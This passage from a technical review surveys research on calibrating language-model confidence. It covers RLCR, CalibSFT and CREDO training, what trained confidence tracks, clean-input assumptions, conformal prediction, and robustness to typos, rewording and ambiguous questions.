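Other groups have repeated the main result. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* used the same reward, written out separately for right and wrong answers, and cut ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy rose slightly. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics. On questions from other fields, ECE was 0.48 to 0.53 with the ordinary reward, 0.20 to 0.28 with RLCR, and 0.16 to 0.19 with their own method, which also uses the model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

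RLCR lowered accuracy in Lee and Lee's tests. On mathematics, the three models scored 0.6, 2.0 and 7.4 percentage points lower than with the ordinary reward. This is consistent with the derivation, which identifies the best possible behaviour but does not guarantee that training reaches it. One possible reason is that p² rises slowly when p is small. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.10 to the ordinary expected reward but only 0.03 to RLCR's.

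### Why training seldom tries low confidence

Reinforcement learning generates several responses to a question, scores them and makes the better ones more likely, so it learns only from responses that the model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) identified this as a bottleneck. They sampled ten responses to each training question from three open models, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of the responses, and usually gave one of a few high values even when the answer was wrong.

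The strength of the push toward a particular number depends on how often the model already states it:

push toward a value = probability of stating it × (its average reward − the overall average reward)

Suppose a model has a 0.3 chance of answering a certain kind of question correctly. It states a confidence of 0.9 in 98% of its responses and 0.3 in the other 2%. The calibration part of the reward averages −0.57 for 0.9 and −0.21 for 0.3, so the overall average is −0.56. The push toward 0.3 is how often the model states it times how far its reward exceeds the overall average, or 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.007. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, about thirteen times as strong. At the original 2% rate, the model would have an 85% chance of never stating 0.3 in a batch of eight responses.

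Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise, and the model kept using only a few confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The bottleneck slows learning but does not stop it. On the final mathematics tests, the RLCR model's AUROC was 0.82, up from 0.72 before training.

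Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning:

1. Sample 50 responses to each training question and mark them right or wrong.
2. Give each response a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own mark, 1 or 0.
3. Select an equal number of responses for each target value.
4. Train the model to state the target confidence after every selected response, but to imitate the reasoning and answer only when the answer is right.

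If 30 of the 50 responses to a question are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The targets average 0.6, the model's success rate, while still separating right answers from wrong ones. The selection in the third step matters because 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1. The fourth step keeps the low-confidence examples that Cacioli's filter removed, without teaching the model to copy the mistakes in them.

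Wang and colleagues tested RLCR and four other methods that reward calibration, with and without CalibSFT. They trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight on other subjects. The table gives average ECE.

| Method | Mathematics: alone | Mathematics: after CalibSFT | Other subjects: alone | Other subjects: after CalibSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
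| ReDoubt | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| CoCA | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| DCPO | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| C3RL | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.17 |

CalibSFT lowered average ECE and raised average AUROC and accuracy for all five methods. On other subjects, AUROC rose by only 0.01 to 0.05. Fine-tuning without the reinforcement learning was less useful on these unfamiliar subjects. It cut ECE from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. The model became less confident, and its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

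### Replacing the written number with a readout

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, avoid the bottleneck by not having the model write a number at all. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and reads their probabilities at a fixed place after the answer:

confidence = p(H) / (p(H) + p(L))

CREDO's confidence has the same form as P(True), but CREDO trains the two probabilities directly. The loss is the squared difference between this confidence and a target that combines the answer's own score with the success rate of the group of responses. The confidence is differentiable, so calculus gives the exact effect of a small change in the network's weights on the loss.

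A model that writes "0.9" and scores badly learns only that 0.9 was a poor choice. If the confidence is instead read from two logits, the derivative also gives the direction of the correction. With a readout of 0.9 and a target of 0.3, it lowers the confidence even if the model has never produced a low value. The logits still change slowly when the confidence c starts very close to 0 or 1, because the derivative includes the factor c(1 − c), which is 0.09 at c = 0.9 but only 0.001 at c = 0.999.

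Fan and colleagues compared CREDO with RLCR and DCPO on Qwen3 8B, training separate models for mathematics and for programming. The table gives the accuracy of the most confident half of the answers and the number of thresholds a developer could choose from.

| Method | Mathematics: accuracy | Mathematics: thresholds | Programming: accuracy | Programming: thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 95.2% | 15 | 80.9% | 12 |
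| DCPO | 95.8% | 22 | 86.3% | 10 |
| CREDO | 98.6% | 372 | 88.5% | 932 |

DCPO and CREDO differ most clearly when a developer uses a confidence threshold to select answers. On programming problems, DCPO gave its highest confidence to half of all answers, so a developer could not select a smaller group of its best ones. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because CREDO also made the model itself more accurate, by giving more weight in training to answers whose outcome was far from the stated confidence.

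To separate the effect of writing a single number from the effect of training, the researchers replaced the written number from RLCR's model with an average over all the digits it might have written, without retraining the model. On mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, but ECE stayed at 0.16. Writing a single number therefore loses some information about which answers are right, but most of the calibration error comes from how the model was trained.

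CalibSFT and CREDO address the same problem. Both groups trained Qwen3 8B on the same collection of mathematics problems, but neither compared its method with the other's. With CalibSFT, the model writes its confidence in the text, where anyone can read it, while CREDO requires access to token probabilities when the model is in use.

### What trained confidence tracks on new questions

A model trained to predict its accuracy could learn which subjects it is good at or detect when it is uncertain between several answers. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, distinguished these possibilities by training ten small open models on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The models estimated their accuracy before answering and without reasoning.

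The researchers defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the right option. To measure consistency, they divided the entropy of the option probabilities by its largest possible value and subtracted the result from 1. A model that gives 0.97 to one wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three has an accuracy of 0.01 but a consistency of 0.88.

Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, confidence read from a probe had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics held out of the training data. But for most models trained on science or medicine, this confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5 9B, trained on medical questions and tested on held-out medical topics, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model gave high confidence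 to many questions on which it consistently chose the same wrong option.

On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The held-out arithmetic questions were easy multiplications, very similar to the easy additions and harder multiplications in the training data. When models trained on arithmetic answered science or medical questions, their confidence also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across all the tests, the less a question resembled the training data, the closer confidence was to consistency.

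Models learned to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to new subjects. On science and medicine, they later learned the accuracy of individual training questions, but this did not carry over even to other topics in the same dataset. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may encode a false claim as firmly as a true one, leaving no internal sign of the error. This would also explain why EliCal needs so few correctness labels, since its first stage teaches the model to track consistency, which transfers. However, the study measured correlation rather than calibration, and confidence that correlates perfectly with accuracy can still be too high throughout.

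Trained confidence therefore generalizes only partly. RLCR greatly reduced calibration error on unfamiliar subjects compared with ordinary training, and two independent groups found the same. But its ECE on those subjects was still between 0.18 and 0.31 across these studies, even with CalibSFT, and AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.71. The questions on unfamiliar subjects were also well-formed and came from standard benchmarks, and the models had at most about 8 billion parameters.

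A model that fell back on the consistency of its answers to set its confidence would produce roughly these results. Its confidence would drop on questions where its answers vary, which lowers ECE, and stay high on mistakes it always repeats. This remains a conjecture for reasoning models, because Yax and colleagues' models answered without reasoning and were not trained with reinforcement learning. A direct test would measure an RLCR model's confidence on self-consistent errors in a subject it was not trained on.

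## What a clean input is and why calibration research relied on it

When Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on unfamiliar subjects, the questions were correctly spelled and had one accepted answer each, but they were new to the model, so they were only partly clean. It helps to consider these properties separately, because a confidence method may still work when inputs lack one of them but fail when they lack another.

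### Four properties of a clean input

A clean input has four properties:

1. Its wording is intact, with no typos, missing words or broken grammar.
2. It has one accepted answer, although that answer may have several wordings.
3. No irrelevant or misleading material surrounds it.
4. It comes from the same kind of source as the calibration set.

The table applies them to five invented inputs, for a system whose calibration set consists of correctly spelled trivia questions.

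| Input | Intact wording | One answer | No stray material | Same source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Georgia? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Waht is the captial of Frnace? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Name a composite number from 1 to 100. | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| What is the capital of France? I think it's Lyon. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A well-formed question about contract law | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

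The question about Georgia has no spelling errors, but the answer is Tbilisi if it means the country and Atlanta if it means the US state. A model could know both capitals and give each answer half the time. If the reference answer is Tbilisi, the judge will mark half of the model's replies wrong. A confidence of 0.5 will then look calibrated, even though the model knows all the relevant facts. The question about France has three typos, but its meaning is clear and its only answer is Paris.

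Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite number (a whole number above 1 that is not prime). There are 74 composite numbers from 1 to 100, so a model that picked a number in that range at random would be right 74% of the time. But its self-consistency, the rate at which its repeated answers match, would be only about 0.01. Methods based on agreement therefore depend heavily on the question having one accepted answer.

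Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, study changes to a question that leave its set of correct answers the same. Such a change can still alter the model's chance of answering correctly, in which case calibrated confidence should change too. Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. The model's estimated probability of knowing the answer, P(IK), was 18% for the question alone and 78% when an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came first. The article made the model much more likely to find the same correct answer, so a method that kept confidence fixed regardless of the surrounding text would have been wrong here.

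An input can also contain a lot of irrelevant text and still match its calibration set. Damani and colleagues used RLCR to train a model on HotpotQA prompts that each contained eight paragraphs, at least six of them irrelevant. The model was much better calibrated on test prompts of the same form than on six other datasets, which consist of plain questions. Similarity to the training prompts seems to have mattered more than the absence of irrelevant text, although the datasets also differ in how many questions the model can answer.

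A model can be poorly calibrated even on clean questions. TriviaQA and TruthfulQA both consist of well-formed questions, but when Tian and colleagues tested GPT-4 on them with the same prompt, the calibration error of its stated confidence was 0.024 on TriviaQA and 0.350 on TruthfulQA.

### Why calibration does not carry over automatically

As the geography and chemistry example showed, a model can lose its calibration when the mix of questions changes, even if the model and the individual questions stay the same. A simple formula gives the size of the error.

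Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on every question and meets two kinds. It is right on 95% of one kind and 45% of the other. If a share w of the questions are of the easier kind, then

accuracy = 0.95w + 0.45(1 − w) = 0.45 + 0.5w

On an even mix, accuracy is 0.70 and the ECE is 0, although confidence is 25 percentage points too low on the easier half and 25 points too high on the harder half. If only a fifth of users' questions are the easier kind, accuracy is 0.55 and the model is overconfident by 15 points. Whoever assembles a benchmark sets the share of easier questions, w, usually without realizing it.

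Accuracy can also change because something has disturbed the questions. Suppose answers with a raw confidence of 0.9 are right 80% of the time on the calibration set, so the developer fits a correction that maps 0.9 to 0.8. Users then send carelessly typed questions, and accuracy at a raw confidence of 0.9 falls to 55%. The correction uses only the raw confidence, so it still returns 0.8, which is now 25 percentage points too high.

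An overall test could easily miss this. If one question in five is carelessly typed, accuracy at that confidence level is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.75. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then only 5 points across all users, but 25 points for people who type carelessly.

A correction can still work when accuracy drops. Suppose the same correction maps a raw confidence of 0.7 to 0.55. If typos lower the raw confidence of those answers from 0.9 to 0.7 while their accuracy falls to 55%, the corrected confidence is still right. The relation between raw confidence and accuracy has to stay the same, and researchers can't test whether it does using clean inputs alone.

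Researchers who proposed corrections knew of this condition. Guo and colleagues state that they assume the training, validation and test sets come from the same distribution. Giovannotti and Gammerman note that the success of temperature scaling depends on how closely the calibration questions resemble the later ones.

### Exchangeability and conformal prediction

Some methods have a mathematical guarantee that depends on an assumption called exchangeability. Examples are exchangeable if every order they could have arrived in is equally probable. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable, and so are questions drawn at random from one large collection. Benchmark questions followed by questions from real users are generally not exchangeable, because someone who saw the whole sequence could often tell where the users' questions begin.

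The best-known guarantee of this kind belongs to conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and others developed from the late 1990s. It returns a set of answers instead of a single confidence, and it promises that the set will contain the right one at least a chosen share of the time. For multiple-choice questions and a target of 90%, a simple version works like this:

1. Take 99 labelled questions. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
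2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 90th as the cut-off.
3. For a new question, score every option in the same way and return those at or below the cut-off.

With n calibration questions and an allowed error rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

If the cut-off is 0.85, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.15. For a new question whose options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two options.

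The proof assumes that the new question is exchangeable with the 99 old ones. Ignoring ties, the score of its right option is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The set misses the right option only when that score falls in the last ten places, which happens 10% of the time. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, although a poor model produces larger sets.

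Without exchangeability, the places are no longer equally likely. Suppose typos lower the probability of the right option so much that its score exceeds 0.85 on 30% of misspelled questions. The sets then contain the right option for only 70% of misspelled questions. The 90% guarantee would have held if the calibration set had contained typos of the same kind and at the same rate as the users' questions. The proof therefore requires the calibration questions and the users' questions to come from matching sources, but they can contain typos. Ambiguous questions cause a different problem, because step 1 needs a right option for each calibration question.

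The guarantee, like calibration, also applies only on average. If half the questions are misspelled, the sets could contain the right option for 99% of the correctly spelled questions and 81% of the misspelled ones, and the overall figure would still be 90%.

Venn-Abers prediction, which comes from the same line of research, also relies on exchangeability. Giovannotti and Gammerman met this requirement by shuffling all their questions together before setting some aside for calibration. They write that the method always calibrates optimally, whatever the temperature. That can hold only for questions from the same source as the calibration set, and a developer cannot include future questions in that set.

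### What the main studies tested

The table lists the test data in six studies that introduced or popularized the main methods, and any tests on shifted or disturbed inputs.

| Study | Test data | Shifted or disturbed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 2017 | Photographs, house numbers, news articles, film reviews | None |
| Kadavath and colleagues, 2022 | Multiple-choice collections, trivia, last words of passages, mathematics, code | P(IK) on new tasks; "none of the above" as an option; wrong and irrelevant hints |
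| Kuhn and colleagues, 2023 | TriviaQA, CoQA | None |
| Tian and colleagues, 2023 | TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA | None |
| *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, 2023 | Eight sets, including mathematics, dates, sport, law and business ethics | Rewordings and misleading hints, used only to produce confidence |
| Damani and colleagues, 2025 | HotpotQA with irrelevant paragraphs, mathematics, other question sets | Models trained on one kind of question and tested on others |

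Only two of the six studies, Kadavath et al. and Damani et al., tested whether confidence stayed calibrated on unfamiliar questions. None of the six measured calibration on misspelled questions or on questions chosen because they had two valid readings.

Studies also used labelled data from the test's own source in less obvious ways. Kadavath and colleagues improved P(True) with worked examples drawn at random from the same evaluation as the question. Tian and colleagues fitted temperatures on one fifth of each dataset and tested them on the rest. For phrases such as "likely", they fitted the values on four fifths and tested them on the remaining fifth. These are sound ways to measure what a correction can achieve with matching data, but they don't show how well a correction fitted on trivia would work on something else.

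*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* did alter its prompts. One of its methods rewords a question several times and counts how often the answers agree. Another adds a misleading hint, on the theory that the hint will not change the model's answer if the model has learned the correct one. With five replies from GPT-3.5, the average AUROC was 0.70 for misleading hints, 0.69 for rewordings and 0.73 for simply repeating the prompt. All three methods were meant to estimate confidence in the answer to the original question. The experiment did not address how to estimate confidence when the user's own question includes a misleading hint.

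### Reasons the researchers gave

Several of these studies explain their choice of data, most often by citing the need to grade answers. Kuhn and colleagues chose question answering partly because correct answers are easier to establish there than in a task like summarization, which would need expensive human evaluation. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* covers only questions with a unique answer and leaves summarization and open-ended questions to later work.

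Tian and colleagues still found marking difficult, especially where a dataset lists one reference answer and no alternative wordings. They used GPT-3.5 as the judge for two of their datasets but switched to GPT-4 for TriviaQA because GPT-3.5 disagreed too often with a human marker.

Altering a question can also make it unanswerable. Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above" in one test, and warned that this could make a question ambiguous or impossible if it had no single best answer to begin with. They judged the procedure sensible for the vast majority of MMLU questions.

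More recent papers describe how narrow this testing has been. According to Bakman and colleagues, researchers typically test these methods on isolated short questions with simple prompts. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, argue that existing evaluations ignore the variability of language. They propose measures that compare a model's confidence across different prompts and answers without using correctness. One advantage they mention is avoiding the need to mark answers, which can be expensive, difficult or noisy, as it is for ambiguous questions and for those whose answers change over time.

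Jawad and Caragea (2026) note in *CaliDist* that earlier research had shown that irrelevant text in a prompt can change a model's answer, but had presented this as a weakness of the models and had not connected it to calibration. They believe they were the first to make that connection formally. Kadavath and colleagues came close in 2022, when they added wrong and irrelevant hints to mathematics problems. They compared P(IK) across kinds of hint but did not compare it with the model's accuracy after each kind.

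These explanations account well for the preference for single-answer questions and for calibration sets that match the test. None of the six studies in the table explains why its questions had no typos, so the likely reasons must be inferred.

### Reasons that can be inferred

The simplest reason calibration research relied on clean inputs is that benchmarks already had them. Benchmark creators wrote or selected questions to measure knowledge, and they removed careless wording because it would have interfered with the measurement. Calibration researchers then reused the questions and reference answers.

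When disturbances are added to clean questions, someone has to check whether each answer has changed. Bakman and colleagues simulated typos by replacing, swapping, deleting or inserting single characters at random. Most such edits leave the answer unchanged, but inserting one letter can turn "When did Charles I of England die?" into a question about Charles II, which changes the answer from 1649 to 1685. If nobody notices, a correct reply is counted as an error and wrongly attributed to the confidence method. Checking four altered versions of 1,000 questions would take one person about 33 hours at half a minute per version.

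Testing altered versions of each question also takes more computation. For one of their baselines, Tian and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, or 10,000 answers for a dataset of 1,000 questions. Adding four altered versions of each question would have raised that to 50,000. They chose ten samples over twenty to save on fees, after finding little difference in calibration, but they do not mention cost as a reason for leaving the questions unaltered.

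Researchers also had reason to use clean inputs because they make results easier to compare. Four of the six studies used TriviaQA, so a new method tested on it can be compared with earlier results, though only roughly, because the models and the marking differ. No altered version of TriviaQA is an equally established benchmark, and two teams that each add their own typos to it create two different tests.

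The usual measures may also have hidden the problem. Many studies report only AUROC or the prediction rejection ratio, which need no threshold and therefore no calibration set. A developer deciding which answers to show does need a threshold, and so has to consider whether the calibration set matches the users' questions. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds for 19 methods and found that most became less reliable when the labelled questions came from a different source.

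### Early studies of distribution shift

Ovadia and colleagues did study changed inputs, in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained image classifiers on ordinary pictures, then tested them on pictures with increasingly severe blur, noise and other damage. They also tested classifiers of news articles and of advertising clicks. Calibration got worse with every method as the damage increased. Temperature scaling fitted on undamaged images worked well on undamaged test images, but under heavy damage it did much worse than averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks.

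Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, extended the question to language models by studying BERT and RoBERTa, two early models that developers adapted to classification tasks. For each of three tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, they trained the models on one dataset and tested them on both that dataset and a harder one from a different source. The models were well calibrated on the familiar dataset, and their calibration error on the unfamiliar one was as much as 3.5 times lower than that of older kinds of network. Temperature scaling improved calibration further on familiar data, but training the models toward slightly less than full certainty was more useful on unfamiliar data.

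The early work on stated confidence also tested transfer. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 on addition and subtraction, then found it moderately calibrated on multiplication, division and questions with several right answers.

These studies show that the field did not overlook shift. By 2019 researchers had good evidence that a correction fitted on clean data could fail on damaged data. But most of that evidence came from classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels. The language tests changed the dataset or the kind of problem, rather than altering a single question by misspelling it, rewording it or putting a false statement next to it, as chatbot users do. Researchers can fairly be criticized for not routinely testing such alterations when they developed confidence methods for chatbots.

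### The case for clean tests

Clean tests are still the right tool for one purpose, finding out whether a model can recognize gaps in its own knowledge. Shorinwa and colleagues distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. They asked GPT-4o mini for the seventh decimal place of the square root of 2, and it answered 6 instead of 5. More training could remove that epistemic uncertainty, but no amount would let a model say exactly how warm it will be tomorrow, because that uncertainty is aleatoric.

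A model's low confidence about the seventh decimal place must come from the model itself, because the question is clear and has a fixed answer. Low confidence about the capital of Georgia could arise because the model has not learned the capitals, or because it has learned both but the question does not specify the country or the US state. A single calibration figure from a test that mixed the two kinds of question would be hard to interpret, because it would not separate these causes.

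Clean results are also necessary for measuring the effect of a disturbance. An ECE of 0.15 on misspelled questions would suggest that the misspellings hurt calibration if the same model had an ECE of 0.03 on the original versions, but not if it had 0.15 on those too. The comparison works best with the same questions in both forms, since otherwise a difference in difficulty could explain the result.

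Ovadia and colleagues found that better calibration on clean data usually did not carry over to better calibration under shift. This undercuts the weaker argument for clean tests, that they identify the best method, because it assumes that methods keep roughly the same order on disturbed inputs. The evidence comes mainly from image classifiers, so it does not establish that the same is true of language models. But it does put the burden of proof on anyone who chooses a confidence method for a public chatbot from its TriviaQA score.

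## Reworded, mistyped, ambiguous and unfamiliar questions

Studies that test language models on altered questions mostly check whether confidence still ranks right answers above wrong ones, whether a confidence threshold still catches the intended share of errors, or whether confidence stays the same when it should. None of these checks measures calibration, and a method can pass one and fail another. If typing errors lower a calibrated model's accuracy but leave its confidence unchanged, its confidence is stable and may rank the answers as well as before, but it is now too high.

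### Typing errors and earlier conversation

Bakman and colleagues tested 19 confidence methods on Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, two models from 2024, using 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and GSM8K. They made one random character edit to each question in one version and two in another. In a separate test, they placed three other questions and their answers before each question, as in a chat. These were either of the same kind as the question or from another field, such as mathematics problems before a trivia question.

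They measured ranking with the prediction rejection ratio. For most methods, neither the typos nor the earlier chat changed it much. The main exception was a method based on the network's attention weights, which ranked answers less well after earlier chat. On GSM8K, earlier mathematics problems improved the ranking from GPT-4o mini's token probabilities.

An instruction to sound certain did more damage. For Llama, the researchers added a prompt telling the model to be confident and avoid hesitation. For GPT-4o mini, they ran 15 rounds of automated search and kept the version that most reduced ranking on 150 trivia questions. Token probabilities in GPT-4o mini were affected most, and methods based on agreement were affected less. The search shows how much damage someone could do on purpose, so ordinary wording is probably less harmful.

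These typos were mild, since one edit in a sixty-character question usually leaves every word recognizable. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) used heavier ones on LLaDA, a model that fills in blanks over several passes instead of writing from left to right. On GSM8K, the AUROC of its confidence fell from 0.666 with clean text to 0.633 with common human misspellings and 0.575 with swapped characters. The model solved 76.5% of the problems with misspellings, which left the numbers intact, but only 37% with swapped characters, partly because a swap can garble a number the problem depends on.

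Typing errors also lower accuracy in ordinary language models. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulated typos using the keyboard layouts of several languages and found consistent losses, especially on reasoning tasks. A ranking measure can't show whether confidence falls along with accuracy.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) is the closest test of this. It studied typed decision models, which receive a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option without writing an answer. One of them, Jev, had an ECE of only 0.019 on clean English requests to a digital assistant. Brom and Weigang used clean text to set probability thresholds above which decisions would reach a target accuracy. Ordinary typing noise then pushed accuracy below the target. A single typo chosen to change a decision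 could do so even when the decision's probability was 0.9999. In exploratory runs, training on noisy text raised accuracy on noisy text without lowering it on clean text. It is unclear how far these results apply to chatbots, which produce their confidence differently.

### Thresholds chosen on other questions

A developer who wants to withhold wrong answers might aim to catch 80% of them, and choose the threshold that does so on a set of labelled questions. The share of wrong answers caught is called recall. If the threshold catches only 65% of the wrong answers to new questions, it has missed its target by 0.15. Bakman and colleagues averaged this miss over targets from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001:

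average recall error = average of |target recall − actual recall|

The table gives the error on TriviaQA questions when the 500 labelled questions came from TriviaQA, Natural Questions (NQ) or GSM8K. A threshold that caught nothing would score 0.5. LARS is a small network trained to predict correctness from the question, the answer and its token probabilities.

| Method | Llama 3 8B: TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B: NQ | Llama 3 8B: GSM8K | GPT-4o mini: TriviaQA | GPT-4o mini: NQ | GPT-4o mini: GSM8K |
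|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 | 0.060 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Token probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 0.049 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.163 | 0.200 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 | 0.084 | 0.131 | 0.142 |
| LARS | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.289 |

For Llama, semantic entropy and P(True) performed equally well when the labelled questions matched the test questions. With thresholds from mathematics problems, semantic entropy's error doubled and P(True)'s grew sevenfold. Although LARS had trained on 18,000 questions from all three sources, its thresholds still didn't carry over. Only four of the 19 methods kept their error below 0.10 in every combination, including those tested on GSM8K: semantic entropy, a version of token probability that gives more weight to important words, and two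 measures of how widely sampled answers spread.

Stated confidence missed its targets on Llama even with matching questions, probably because models output only a few round numbers. If 40% of the wrong answers have a stated confidence of exactly 0.95, a threshold catches either all of them or none. One other method also had a high error on matching questions. It rewords each question five times and measures how the answers split, which gives only seven possible scores.

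A developer who promises users 95% accuracy needs to know what share of the accepted answers are right, which recall does not show. Brom and Weigang set a confidence threshold for Jev that was meant to give 95% accuracy on accepted answers in English, then applied it to 51 other languages and regional variants. Accuracy reached 95% in eight of them.

Thresholds can miss their target accuracy even when the kind of question stays the same. Developers often pick the lowest threshold that reached the target on the calibration set, which favours thresholds that did well by luck. In 147 of 190 evaluations where the calibration and test questions came from the same source, thresholds chosen this way missed the target more than 5% of the time, the limit Brom and Weigang set. A stricter procedure called Learn then Test accepts a threshold only with statistical evidence that its true accuracy meets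 the target. It met this requirement in all 190 evaluations, but failed in two of six further checks on new requests from the same collection. Like temperature scaling, it offers no protection when the kind of question changes.

### Reworded instructions

Xia and colleagues studied whether confidence changes when it should and otherwise stays the same. They tested ten methods on 11 models from five families, including GPT-4o, with four sets of factual questions. They used three measures:

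- **Robustness.** Ask each question with ten versions of the instructions and keep the versions that produced an equivalent answer. Robustness is 1 minus the standard deviation of their confidence, averaged over questions.
- **Stability.** Sample ten answers to one prompt and take the largest group with the same meaning. Stability is 1 minus the standard deviation of confidence within that group, again averaged.
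- **Sensitivity.** Find the average difference in confidence between the largest group and the smallest, then subtract the average difference within the largest. Sensitivity is the absolute value of the result, averaged over questions.

Suppose two sampled answers are "Olympia", with confidences of 0.80 and 0.90, and a third is "Corinth", with 0.50. The average difference in confidence between the groups is 0.35. Within the "Olympia" group it is 0.05 rather than 0.10, because the formula also pairs each answer with itself. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a sensitivity of 0.30 for this question.

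In a simulation, a predictor scored well on the usual measures without looking at the answers it was rating. The researchers invented 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each, and the predictor gave every answer its question's true success rate. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC 0.83, which would be good results for a real method. But its sensitivity was 0, so it could not help choose between two answers to the same question.

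The table gives averages over the models on SciQ.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Token probability, Platt scaling | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| P(True) | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| SAPLMA | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Stated confidence | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
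| P(IK) | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Confidence changed little when the instructions changed, but also when the answer's meaning changed. P(IK) scores 0 on sensitivity to meaning by design, because it is computed from the question alone. Stated confidence scored only 0.03, even though its input includes the answer.

Robustness and sensitivity depend on the scale of the confidence scores as well as their quality. Platt scaling left the AUROC of token probability at 0.68 but raised robustness from 0.94 to 0.99 and cut sensitivity from 0.17 to 0.04, as would happen if it squeezed the same ranking into a narrower range. A predictor that always gave the same confidence would be perfectly robust. High sensitivity isn't always good either, because two different wrong answers should both get low confidence. Sensitivity also ignores direction, so a method scores just as well if it gives the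 wrong answer higher confidence than the right one.

The researchers also reworded only the instructions, for example from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", and kept the question fixed to avoid making it ambiguous. These results therefore show robustness only to small changes in the instructions. Kim and Kang found that a larger change of prompt could change token probabilities greatly. Xia and colleagues also left out self-consistency and other sampling methods, because their measures already require several answers to each question. Bakman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mahaut and colleagues that paraphrased and translated questions and found that confidence methods performed inconsistently.

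### Several valid answers and missing details

Rewording an instruction doesn't change the right answer, but some questions have several right answers or can't be answered without more information. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda et al., 2026) separates these cases with 539 sets of three related questions. The first version has a single right answer, so only missing knowledge should make a model uncertain. The second accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out a necessary detail, for example by writing "that region" instead of naming it, so the model should ask what the user means. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and people checked them, editing or rejecting 41% of the underspecified drafts and 16% of the single-answer ones.

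The researchers tested 16 methods on five models. They measured how well each method ranked answers with a prediction rejection ratio, calculated by removing up to 75% of the answers. They mixed underspecified questions with single-answer ones, and counted a response to an underspecified question as correct only if the model asked for clarification. The table gives averages over the five models.

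| Method | One answer | Several valid answers | One answer and underspecified | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |

On average, all 16 methods ranked answers best when each question had only one valid answer. Stated confidence was the second-best method on those questions but the worst on questions with several valid answers.

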